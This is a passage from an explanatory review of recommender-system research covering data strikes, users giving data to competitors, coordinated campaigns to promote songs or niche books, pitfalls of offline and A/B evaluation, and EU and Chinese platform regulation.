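On the smaller dataset, the full model surfaced 77.4% of hits. A boycott by 30% of users cut this to 53.9%, while a strike by 30% cut it only to 76.7%. Almost all of the boycott's effect comes from people leaving. If 30% of users left and accuracy didn't change, the score would fall to about 54.2%, so the lost data account for only about 0.3 points of the drop.

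The strike's effect looks larger when compared with what personalization adds. Ranking films by average rating, without personalization, already finds about 76.0% of hits, because people mostly rate films they like. Personalization adds 1.4 points, and the strike removed half of that gain. Vincent, Hecht and Sen argue that such small differences can be worth a lot of money, citing Netflix's report that personalization increased engagement with recommended titles two to four times.

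### Who bears the loss

The strikers bear most of it. The table shows how much of the benefit of personalization disappears when 30% of users strike:

| | 1 million ratings | 20 million ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Loss across all users | 50% | 37% |
| Loss among people who did not strike | 25% | 4% |

Strikers lose all personalization, so they account for roughly 30 of the 50 percentage points lost on the smaller dataset and 30 of the 37 lost on the larger one. On the larger dataset, 77% of users would have to strike before the rest lost a quarter of their benefit. The remaining ratings probably repeat most of the patterns in the deleted ones. Strikers contribute no ratings but still benefit from other people's through the averages.

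Random strikers leave behind plenty of people with similar tastes. Vincent, Hecht and Sen therefore also simulated strikes by half of a particular group, and measured the percentage change in surfaced hits for people who did not strike:

| Half of this group strikes | Change for the group's other half | Change for people outside the group |
|---|---|---|
| Women | −0.38% | −0.09% |
| Men | −0.71% | −0.64% |
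| Under-18s | −0.27% | −0.03% |
| Horror fans | −0.24% | −0.03% |
| Most active tenth of users | −0.76% | −0.45% |

Women's data mattered about four times as much to other women as to men. Men supply three-quarters of the ratings, and their strike affected both sexes about equally. These changes are small, but personalization adds only about 1.8% to the score, so the women who did not strike lost roughly a fifth of the benefit of personalization. But data from similar people did not always help. When half the artists in the data went on strike, recommendations for the other artists improved slightly.

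A strike by the most active users harmed non-strikers 1.84 times as much as a strike by random users with the same number of ratings. This result supports the finding of Liu, Weis and colleagues that some active users' data are especially valuable, and here a larger volume of data can't explain the difference.

Groups with distinctive tastes tended to have a larger effect on their own members, but a few extreme groups probably account for much of this pattern. The correlation was 0.55, while the rank correlation, which is less sensitive to extremes, was 0.18 and not statistically significant. If the pattern is real, it creates a problem for strike organizers. A strike by women would mainly harm women who hadn't joined it, and Vincent, Hecht and Sen expect that to discourage some people from joining.

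### Giving data to a competitor

*Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2020) defines data leverage as the power people have over technology companies because the companies depend on their data. People can use it by striking, helping a competitor, or "data poisoning", which means supplying data designed to make a model worse.

Deleting old data in a data strike has little effect until the company retrains its models or discards the ones it trained on that data. People may also think they have withdrawn when they haven't. *Data Leverage* cites a study of people who left the dating app Grindr, in which only a minority of those who deleted the app tried to close their accounts or remove their data.

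In *Can "Conscious Data Contribution" Help Users to Exert "Data Leverage" Against Technology Companies?*, Vincent and Hecht (2021) simulated users who give copies of their data to a small competitor. They tested two recommendation tasks and two classification tasks. With data from 20% of users, the competitor got at least 80% of the way to the best achievable performance on all four. In some cases, data from 5% of users was enough to get it halfway.

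Extra data usually helps less as a dataset grows, so a company with almost no data gains a lot from the first contributions. The same diminishing returns make data strikes weak, because a large company that loses 20% of its users' data still has the other 80%. Contributors can also keep their recommendations, since giving away a copy of their data doesn't require deleting the original. But the main test measured how well each company served the people whose data it held, so it may overstate how well the competitor would serve newcomers.

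### Collecting less data from everyone

A platform can also choose to hold less data. Under the European Union's data protection law, companies should limit personal data to what they need for a stated purpose, a principle known as data minimization. Li, Sonboli and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Implications of Data Minimization in Deep Collaborative Filtering*, tested how this affects different groups of users. They started with a random 5% of the training data from 5,536 MovieLens users. In each round, the system asked every user about 20 more films, then retrained on the answers. The table gives the difference between men's and women's average NDCG@10 with LightGCN:

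| Films the system asked about | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random films | 0.012 | 0.020 | 0.034 |
| Films it expected the user to have chosen | 0.038 | 0.078 | 0.079 |
| Popular films | 0.059 | 0.075 | 0.085 |

Li, Sonboli and colleagues conclude that choosing data in these ways harms fairness. But the gap between men and women grew as the system collected more data, so by this measure a platform that stopped early would treat them more equally. That may only be because everyone's recommendations are poor at first, which leaves little room for a gap. The measure also doesn't show whether men or women were served better. Reporting each group's accuracy separately would show whether a smaller gap came from helping one group or from serving both badly.

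Asking about popular films initially produced the most uneven exposure across film genres, though the imbalance shrank in later rounds. Li, Sonboli and colleagues also cite a 2020 study by Biega and others, which found that a recommender can keep its average quality with less data while quality falls much more for some users than for others.

### Promoting a song by rearranging playlists

Users can also coordinate to add data. In 2023, Hardt and others introduced a framework for studying this, called algorithmic collective action. In their experiments, participants gave their data a shared signal and a chosen label, so that a classifier learned to associate the two. If enough engineers put the same unusual phrase in their CVs, for instance, a model might classify any CV containing that phrase as an engineer's.

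Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, applied the idea to fans who want to promote a new song. They used a model that Deezer had deployed to suggest songs for continuing a playlist, and trained it on 980,000 Spotify playlists. Each participant added the song to one playlist and changed nothing else. The researchers measured:

amplification = share of test playlists for which the model recommends the song / share of playlists that participants changed

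An amplification of 1 means that the song is as common in the recommendations as in the training data. The results depended heavily on where fans put the song:

| Position of the song | 0.02% of playlists changed | 0.1% changed | 0.2% changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| After the playlist's rarest song | 22.8 | 16.4 | 10.7 |

With about 200 fans, 0.02% of the total, placing the song at random had no effect, but placing it after the rarest song in each playlist got it recommended for about 0.46% of test playlists. The model recommends only the songs that best fit a playlist, so a song with weak evidence spread across many contexts may never be recommended. Nearly half of the tracks in the data appear only once. If a fan places the new song after one of these tracks, it may be the only song that follows that track in the data.

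Larger groups did better by placing the song just before a popular one, which concentrates their evidence on similar contexts. A group with 2% of playlists achieved an amplification of about 10, so the model recommended the song for roughly a fifth of test playlists.

Listeners lost little. Even when participants controlled more than 3% of playlists, fewer than 15% of the song's recommendations replaced one that the listener would have wanted. The recommendations participants received were as accurate as before. Other artists lost exposure because recommendation lists have a fixed length, but the losses were spread across songs of all levels of popularity.

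### How strongly to boost a niche item

Fans in the playlist experiment promote a song they like, whereas Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, study mainstream users who promote something they don't care for so that the recommender will show it to people who do. The motive comes from real campaigns, such as those on TikTok where users deliberately interacted with posts about marginalized authors because they believed the algorithm was suppressing them.

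In one model, compression can drop a minority's tastes because the recommender keeps only layers whose singular value exceeds a cut-off. Without a campaign, it keeps all of the majority's layers and none of the minority's, so majority users get their favourites while minority users get popular items they don't want.

Suppose 100 listeners like only a hit, A, and four like only a niche song, X, each with a score of 1. The two layers have singular values of 10 and 2, and the cut-off is 3, so the model drops the second layer. Now 50 of the hit's fans pretend to like X as well:

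| Score that participants give X | Singular value of the second layer | X's fans get | Participants get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | A | A |
| 0.2 | 2.2 | A | A |
| 0.8 | 4.1 | X | A |
| 1.2 | 5.2 | X | X |

A score of 0.2 is too low to bring the second layer above the cut-off. With a score of 1.2, the model keeps the layer but wrongly classifies the participants as fans of X, so it no longer recommends the song they like. A score of 0.8 avoids both problems.

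Having more participants doesn't always help. If all 100 fans of the hit, A, gave X a score of 0.8, the second layer's singular value would fall to 1.6 and the system would still recommend A to X's fans. Everyone who liked A would also appear to like X, so the model could treat liking A and liking X as one shared taste.

Fedorova and colleagues prove that a campaign works if the score η that participants give the niche item meets two conditions. First, η must be lower than the score that any majority user gives their favourite. Second, if L is the cut-off:

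L² < min(σ², cη² + r²) − ηa√n

Here c is the number of participants, r² is the sum of the squared scores from the item's real fans, and σ is the smallest singular value among the majority's layers. The number of popular items is n, and a is the participants' total score for the popular item they rate highest as a group. The term cη² grows with the strength of the boost. The last term makes the condition harder to meet when participants have the same tastes.

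These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. With a score of 0.8 and 50 participants, the right-hand side is 32 + 4 − 40 = −4, which is below L² = 9, yet the campaign succeeds. The guarantee never applies when all participants have the same favourite, because the last term is then larger than everything they add. Such people may be the easiest to recruit, for instance through a fan club.

The proof covers an item whose fans like nothing else. When the conditions hold, those fans get what they want and no majority user is worse off, but other minority users still get items they don't want. Fedorova and colleagues also give a procedure for finding a suitable η. It requires estimates of the cut-off and of other users' tastes, but it still works if those estimates are slightly off.

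They argue that the platform gains too, even though participants see their campaign as a protest. If the platform values accurate recommendations, it gains because more users get their favourites. If it values engagement, it gains because the model defines engagement as the sum of all reported scores. In the example, participants add 50 × 0.8 = 40 units of engagement with a song they don't enjoy. A real platform might earn money from that in the short run, but it would have a less accurate record of what those users like.

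### The Goodreads experiment

Fedorova and colleagues then simulated a campaign on Goodreads, a site where readers keep "shelves" of books they have read or want to read. They fine-tuned a small language model (1.5 billion parameters) on 85,238 users' histories with young-adult books. For each user, the model received up to 25 earlier interactions and four books from 2015, and had to pick the two that the user had shelved.

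The campaign promoted ten books by little-known authors. Its participants were a random 80% of the users who had shelved one of the 30 most popular books. In each participant's data, the researchers replaced the less popular of the two correct answers with one of the ten promoted books. They also added earlier books by one, three or seven of the promoted authors to the participant's history.

The researchers tested the effect on readers who had actually shelved a promoted book. In each case, the model chose among the promoted book, another book the reader had shelved, and two popular books the reader had not. Across all ten promoted books, the original model picked the promoted book in 47 of 149 cases (32%). After a campaign in which participants added one earlier book, the model picked it in 145 cases (97%). Adding seven earlier books was no more effective, with the promoted book picked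 in 142 cases.

Each book had only 10 to 26 test readers, but the overall improvement is far too large to be chance. Still, the model may have learned to pick a promoted book whenever possible, rather than learning who likes it, because the book was nearly always a correct answer when it appeared in the altered training data. Offering the promoted books to readers who had not shelved them would show which of these the model learned.

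The campaign also made the model less accurate. The share of users for whom it got both books right fell from 66.9% to between 64.0% and 65.1%, or about 380 to 620 fewer of the 21,310 test users. Fedorova and colleagues call the loss of accuracy minimal because the share for whom the model got at least one book right fell by no more than 0.2 percentage points, from 98.8%, but random guessing would achieve 83% by that measure. The experiment doesn't show which readers were worse off, but it doesn't reproduce the theory's result that no one in the majority is.

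### Would enough people take part?

The Goodreads simulation assumes a very large campaign. Fedorova and colleagues expect that fewer participants would also work, but didn't test this because retraining the model took too much computation. The playlist experiment suggests that a small group can succeed if its members know exactly where to put their data.

Some people already act this way on their own. In May 2025, Fedorova and colleagues surveyed 100 people in the United States through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Fifty-seven thought that their behaviour affected other people's recommendations, and 32 had tried to influence those recommendations. Twenty had interacted with something so that more people would see it, mostly to support particular creators, and 20 had avoided something so that fewer people would see it. The sample is small, and people who take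 online surveys may be unusually familiar with how platforms work. The researchers also asked whether people had ever done this, not whether they would join a coordinated campaign.

Vincent, Hecht and Sen consider a data strike by 30% of a platform's users realistic because between 28% and 35% of people in European and American surveys had boycotted a product or bought one for political reasons. But those boycotts and purchases involved many companies at different times. Getting 30% of one platform's users to delete their data at once would be much harder.

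Organizers also need to show people that taking part makes a difference. According to *Out of Site* (2019), participants in online boycotts often can't tell whether the boycotts are working. The paper describes a browser extension that automates boycotts and reports their effects to everyone involved. Reporting the effects of a data strike would be harder, because outsiders can't retrain the platform's model to see how much worse it has become.

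Playlist campaigns need less commitment but more information. To find the rarest song in each playlist, fans must know how often songs appear in the platform's training data. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner used Spotify's public play counts instead. With these counts, a group with 1% of playlists achieved more than 85% of the amplification it would have had with perfect information, and a group with 0.1% achieved about half.

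### The same methods in other hands

Anyone can use these methods, not only neglected artists or readers. One person who controls 200 playlists can do what 200 fans can, and a star can recruit far more fans than a newcomer. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner acknowledge both risks. Security researchers already study "shilling", in which someone uses fake profiles to push a product up the recommendations. Vincent, Hecht and Sen warn that a company could also simulate data strikes to find out which groups its recommender can do without, then ignore those groups' interests.

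Defenses against manipulation may also block legitimate campaigns. Each fan adds only one song to an otherwise ordinary playlist, which leaves the playlist mostly unchanged for its listeners but makes the campaign hard to detect. A fraudster who copies existing playlists and adds a song to each would produce nearly the same data. To tell them apart, a platform would need other evidence, such as whether the accounts belong to different people. It could also check whether listeners outside the group finish the song when the system recommends it, which would show whether the campaign had found an audience or only gained exposure.

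## Checking a change and meeting legal duties

After a platform reweights its training data or re-ranks its lists, it has to find out who gained and who lost. Although tests on past data are easy to run, they favour systems that recommend what people have already seen. Tests on live users avoid that problem, but people inside and outside the test share a model and a catalogue, so the change can affect both groups. The law requires some platforms to explain their recommenders and assess the risks, but it has far fewer requirements about who benefits from whose data.

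### Why past data can reject a good correction

Suppose the old recommender showed Ana only hits, and she watched three of them. An auditor hides those three films and compares two five-film lists. The old recommender's list contains two of the hidden films. The corrected list contains one of them, plus two obscure films that Ana would have enjoyed but had never come across. She would like three films on the new list and two on the old one, yet her recall falls from 0.67 to 0.33.

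Chen and colleagues call this problem exposure bias. According to *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation* (2026), counting missing clicks as dislikes distorts comparisons systematically, so more data of the same kind won't fix the problem.

Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026), in *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*, measured how far such tests can be trusted. They ranked about a hundred versions of common recommenders by the usual method, then ranked them again using much more complete records of what people like. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

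For MovieLens, the fuller records came from 51 people who rated how much they wanted to see each film in a large pool of recommendations. For top-ten lists of films that people were very interested in, the best agreement between an ordinary test and the test on the fuller records was τ = 0.29. The two tests ordered about 65% of pairs of recommenders the same way, compared with 50% expected by chance. The recommender that did best on the fuller records came 40th of 97 in that ordinary test.

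The results were worse for KuaiRec, a dataset from a Chinese short-video app in which 1,411 people had seen nearly all of 3,327 videos. Every version of the usual test gave a negative τ, from −0.17 to −0.59, so it put most pairs in the wrong order. Parajuli and colleagues did not isolate the cause. The test ignored the order in which people watched the videos, and it treated the share of a video watched as a rating, which may have hurt some models. The study is still a good reason to use tests on past data to choose what to try next, not to prove that a correction worked.

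### Why a sample of items can reverse the order

Ranking a whole catalogue for every user takes a lot of computation, so many researchers rank each hidden item against a small random sample. Krichene and Rendle (2020), in *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation*, show that this can change which recommender looks best, however many times one repeats the test. In their example, three recommenders each rank 10,000 items in five tests, with one hidden item per test:

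| | Ranks of the hidden items | Recall@10, all items | Recall@10, sample of 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 0 | 1.00 |
| B | 40, 40, 8,437, 9,266, 4,482 | 0 | 0.40 |
| C | 212, 2, 743, 5,342, 1,548 | 0.20 | 0.57 |

Only C puts a hidden item in a top ten, but the sample makes A look perfect. An item ranked 100th has 99 items above it. A random sample of 99 items contains about one of those on average, so the item appears to rank second. On real MovieLens data, Krichene and Rendle found that sampling made the worst recommender look like the best on several measures, including recall and NDCG.

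They suggest scaling the rank back up. If the catalogue has n items, the sample has m, and the hidden item comes in place r̃ within the sample, the estimated rank is:

r̂ = 1 + (n − 1)(r̃ − 1) / m

Here, the formula converts first place in the sample to rank 1 and second place to rank 102, with nothing in between. An item whose true rank is 100 comes first in 37% of samples, and each time the formula counts it as a success. The corrected recall is 0.37 for A, 0.27 for B and 0.22 for C, which is still the wrong order. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Item Sampling for Recommendation Evaluation*, call this weakness with short lists a "blind spot" and propose better estimates. Krichene and Rendle found that corrected scores identified the right order more often than uncorrected ones in tests on real data, but their main advice is to avoid sampling.

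Later evidence mostly supports them. According to *Back to All-Entity Ranking* (2026), Dallmann and others found that sampling also changed the order of recommenders that learn from sequences of actions. In one possible exception, Parajuli and colleagues found that drawing popular items more often brought the top-ten results slightly closer to people's stated interests (τ of 0.29 against 0.26 with all items), but for lists of 100 it cut τ from 0.43 to 0.18.

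Measuring recall on a sample of items can make a correction for niche users look far better than it is. If the new model moves their favourite items from 5,000th place to 100th, sampled recall rises sharply, though hardly anyone will scroll that far. Zhang and colleagues also used samples of 99 items to test their contribution rule, so somebody should repeat those comparisons with the full catalogue.

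### How benefits leak in a live test

In a live experiment, or A/B test, a platform randomly assigns users to the new version or the old one and compares the two groups. This lets the platform see how people respond to the new version, but both versions usually train on clicks from both groups. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call the resulting error symbiosis bias.

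Suppose a correction that shows people more niche songs directly raises their recall by 0.002. It also produces data that improve the shared model, which would add 0.008 to everyone's recall if all users had the new version and 0.004 if half did. In a test on half the users, the treated group gains 0.002 + 0.004 = 0.006 and the untreated group gains 0.004. The measured effect is the difference, 0.002, although a full launch would raise recall by 0.010. The missing benefit is outflow from treated users' data, some of which reached the untreated group even though the comparison assumes that group is unaffected.

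Brennan and colleagues found signs of such a leak in a large commercial recommender. The platform boosted recently published content in a quarter of countries. People in the other countries also began to consume more of it, especially where their viewing overlapped most with viewing in the treated countries. This is a correlation between countries, so shared trends could explain part of it.

Leaks can also make the worse version win. Suppose version X shows a random film one time in ten to learn what people click on, while version Y always shows the current leader. Of two new films, 60% of people would click on one and 40% on the other. Once X has found the better film, its click rate is 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 50% = 59%. Y on its own settles on the worse film half the time and averages 50%. If they share data, Y learns from X's trials and gets 60%, so Y wins the test. After Y launches and replaces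 X, there are no random trials to learn from, and the average falls to 50%.

In *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, Li, Wang and Wang (2025) prove that this reversal happens in a standard model when the worse version explores too little. If the worse version explores too much, the test still picks the right winner. They suggest giving the apparent winner more users in stages. If overall results get worse as its share grows, it was probably benefiting from data the other version collected by exploring.

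Tests on providers leak in a different way, because providers compete for the same places. Suppose ten artists have 100 recommendations each, and the platform boosts five of them. Those five rise to 120 and the other five fall to 80, so the test shows that a boost is worth 40 recommendations. If the platform boosted all ten, each would be back at 100.

### Designs that reduce the leak

The platform can separate the arms in several ways. The last column applies Brennan and colleagues' formulas to the niche-song example, where the true gain is 0.010:

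| Design | What the platform does | Gain the test reports |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | Assigns users at random; both versions share all data | 0.002 |
| Separate data | Trains each version only on its own arm | 0.006 |
| Clusters | Assigns whole communities or countries, with 25% of influence crossing between clusters | 0.008 |
| Separate users and items | Also gives each arm half of the catalogue | 0.006 |

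Separate data still understates the gain because each version learns from only half of the users. Clusters do better because they keep most of the people who influence one another in the same arm, but this advantage disappears if users in different clusters have similar tastes. The design in the last row assumes that the smaller catalogue harms both versions equally. It is also the only one of the four designs that stops treated and untreated providers from competing for the same users.

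In Brennan and colleagues' simulations of 100 users and 1,000 items, all three alternatives reduced the error at the main setting. Separating both users and items worked best and clusters worked worst, the reverse of the order in the table. The order depends on how well the clusters fit and on which recommenders the platform is comparing.

Separating users and items has its own drawback. In *The Price of Isolation*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured it at Snap, the company behind Snapchat, by running the same recommender in every arm of an experiment. One arm drew on 70% of creators and another on 10%, with equal numbers of viewers. Viewers with the smaller catalogue spent 12.3% less time on new and little-known posts and finished 19.0% fewer of them. Only the catalogue differed between the arms, so the smaller choice caused these drops.

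If an arm keeps a share p of the catalogue, Shen and colleagues estimate the loss as:

loss = 1 − p^(1/α)

They fitted α = 14.9 for viewing time and 9.2 for finished posts. To keep the loss of viewing time below 5%, each arm needs 47% of users and creators. The same limit for finished posts requires 62% in each arm, which is impossible with two arms. The formula also understated the loss in an arm with 2% of creators. Shen and colleagues expect steeper losses wherever good content is scarce, so this design may work worst for testing a change meant to help niche users.

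*One-Sided Randomization in Two-Sided Platform Experiments* (Johari and Murthy, 2026) recommends randomizing the side with fewer members if the platform can randomize only one. Suppose 100 travellers are choosing among 10,000 rooms. If some rooms get a better description, they mostly take bookings from the other rooms, so randomizing rooms exaggerates the benefit. Randomizing travellers avoids most of this bias, because they rarely want the same room. Randomizing the 10,000 rooms also wouldn't make the result much more precise, since there can be at most 100 bookings. The proof assumes that each room can take only one booking, so it doesn't apply directly to songs, which any number of people can play.

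A platform can also switch everyone between the old and new versions every few days. This avoids splitting the catalogue, but the model carries what it learned in one period into the next.

### How many users a test needs

*All about sample-size calculations for A/B testing* (2023) gives a standard formula for the number of users in each arm. If σ is the standard deviation of the score among users and δ is the smallest change worth detecting, then:

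n = 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)² / δ² ≈ 16σ² / δ²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when there is no effect, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change of size δ. For a recall change of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.2:

n ≈ 16 × 0.04 / 0.0001 = 6,400

To measure how the change affects one group, the auditor needs 6,400 members of that group in each arm. If the group makes up 5% of users, the test requires 6,400 / 0.05 = 128,000 users per arm, or 256,000 in total. A test with only 6,400 users per arm would include 320 members of the group in each. It could reliably detect only changes of about 0.045 or more for them, so it could miss a loss four times as large as the gain it was designed to detect.

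Showing that one group gained more than another takes still more people. If each group is 5% of users and their gains differ by 0.01, the test needs about 256,000 users per arm, because both groups' results contain random error. Checking 20 groups separately also raises the chance of at least one false alarm from 5% to 64%, assuming the results are independent. Dividing the 5% limit among the 20 groups keeps the overall chance to at most 5%, but raises the number of users needed to test each 5% group to about 240,000 per arm.

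These figures also assume that users' results are independent of each other. People in one country or community tend to respond alike, so a test that assigns whole clusters provides less information per person. With clusters of 100 people and a correlation of only 0.02 within each, the test needs roughly three times as many users. *Choosing Online Experiment Designs under Interference in Ads, Recommendations, and Member-Experience Systems* (2026) likewise notes that, for live tests generally, the number of rows in the data doesn't determine how small an effect a test can detect.

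### What an audit should report

An auditor who checks a correction should publish at least the following:

- Participants: how many users, providers and items the test covered, whom it left out (new accounts, for example), and what the arms shared.
- Benefit measure: which score the auditor used, whether it covered the whole catalogue, and any setting, such as the α of an inequality index, that could change which method looks fairer.
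- Groups: how the auditor drew the boundaries, how many people each group contained, and whether the auditor chose the groups before seeing the results.
- Uncertainty: a range for each group's change, not only for the average, with the number of groups checked.
- Who lost: the number of users and providers who did worse and by how much, including those inside a group that gained on average.
- Results over time: the same figures after several rounds of retraining.

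Researchers often omit some of these checks. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* found that 54% of the studies it reviewed measured only performance and 17% only fairness, so most of the studies didn't show the trade-off between the two. Researchers can also easily miss losses within a group. In tests on Amazon beauty products, *Post-hoc Provider Fairness Adaptation via Hierarchical Exposure Alignment* (2026) found that most existing methods spread exposure more evenly between groups of providers but less evenly within them. In simulations, Holzleitner and colleagues found that two re-ranking methods could have lasting effects, but only with suitable settings.

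### The EU's Digital Services Act

The main European law on recommenders is the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022). It covers online platforms, such as TikTok and Amazon's marketplace, which store and publish material that their users supply. A service such as Netflix, which chooses and licenses its own catalogue, generally falls outside these rules. The Act imposes its strictest duties on "very large" platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

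- Article 27 requires platforms, except small businesses, to explain in plain language the main criteria their recommenders use and why some count more than others. They must also describe any options users have to change them.
- Articles 34 and 35 require very large platforms to assess "systemic risks" at least once a year and to reduce them. These include risks to public health, children, elections and fundamental rights such as non-discrimination. As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the assessment must take account of how the recommender works.
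- Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling, meaning automated analysis of a person's characteristics or behaviour.
- Article 40 lets approved researchers request internal data from very large platforms to study systemic risks. This route opened in October 2025. Researchers can also request access to data that is already public.

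The risk assessment comes closest to an audit of who benefits. If a job site's recommender served women worse than men, that could be a risk of discrimination. But the Act doesn't prescribe recall by group or any other measure of benefit, so a platform may study the risk another way.

The European Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data. In November 2026 it provisionally concluded that TikTok had not properly assessed or reduced the risk that its recommender draws people into "rabbit holes" of similar videos, for instance about sadness or weight loss (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*). TikTok disputes this, according to Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026). On 3 December the Commission also issued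 a preliminary finding against Meta, but that one concerns scam advertisements (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

In the TikTok case, the Commission objects that the feed treats repeated watching as a sign of interest and recommends more of the same. This matters for measuring benefit, because an auditor who counted viewing time as benefit would conclude that the feed benefits users who watch repeatedly.

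### Rules on sellers' data

The EU's Digital Markets Act (2022) applies to "gatekeepers", companies that the European Commission designates because businesses depend on them to reach customers. By May 2024 they included Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and ByteDance (TikTok's owner), but not Netflix or Spotify.

Article 6(2) bars a gatekeeper from using non-public data generated by businesses on its platform, or by their customers there, to compete with those businesses. If a certain kind of camping stove sells well for a small shop on Amazon, Amazon may not use those sales figures to launch its own. Article 6(5) bars gatekeepers from ranking their own products more favourably than similar ones from other sellers. Article 6(10) gives businesses free access to the data that their own activity generates.

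Breaches can bring fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover, or 20% for repeat offences. The first fines, in April 2025, were €500 million for Apple, over limits on telling customers about cheaper offers outside its app store, and €200 million for Meta, over the choice it gave users about combining their personal data. Neither fine concerned sellers' data. The Commission had dealt with Amazon's use of sellers' data under ordinary competition law in 2022, when Amazon promised not to use it in its own retail business.

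The older platform-to-business regulation (2019) covers many more companies. It requires online marketplaces to tell sellers the main criteria behind their rankings, any advantages they give their own products, and what data sellers can and can't see, but it doesn't require them to share the data. In November 2025 the Commission proposed repealing the regulation because newer laws overlap with it. Its duties continue until a repeal takes effect, so a seller who wants to rely on them should first check whether that has happened.

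### China's rules on recommendation algorithms

China has regulated recommendation algorithms directly since March 2022, and its rules cover services of any size. Providers must tell users the basic principles, purposes and main workings of their algorithms. They must let users turn off personalized recommendations and select or delete the labels the system uses to describe them. The rules also forbid algorithms that encourage addiction or that set unreasonably different prices or other terms based on a customer's habits.

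Some of these duties go further than European law. Providers must regularly review their models, data and results, and providers that can influence public opinion must register their algorithms with the authorities. Companies that use algorithms to assign work, such as food delivery services, must protect workers' pay and rest. Providers must also promote "mainstream values", so the regulators' aims include political control as well as consumer protection.

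The maximum fine under the rules themselves is only 100,000 yuan (roughly €12,000), though other laws can bring heavier penalties. The authorities also enforce the rules through campaigns. In one, from November 2024 to February 2025, they told companies to correct problems such as narrow feeds, manipulated rankings and price discrimination.

### What no one has to measure

None of these rules requires a platform to measure inflow or outflow, for individuals or groups, or to report what one group of users would lose if another group left. A platform can explain its criteria, assess its risks and offer a feed without profiling, and still not know whether niche users' data mainly help mainstream users.

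The same gap exists among sellers. The Digital Markets Act stops Amazon from using a shop's data to compete with that shop, but it doesn't require Amazon to measure how the data help other sellers. If the recommender learns from the shop's customers that people who buy tents also want stoves, Amazon can recommend a rival shop's stove to the next person who buys a tent.

Opting out of profiling can make the exchange more one-sided. Article 38 covers the feed a person receives, but not what the platform learns from that person's clicks. Data protection law limits how the platform can use those clicks, but where it allows their use, someone who chooses the feed without profiling could still improve other people's recommendations while losing most of the benefit of their own. Platforms do not have to check how often this happens.
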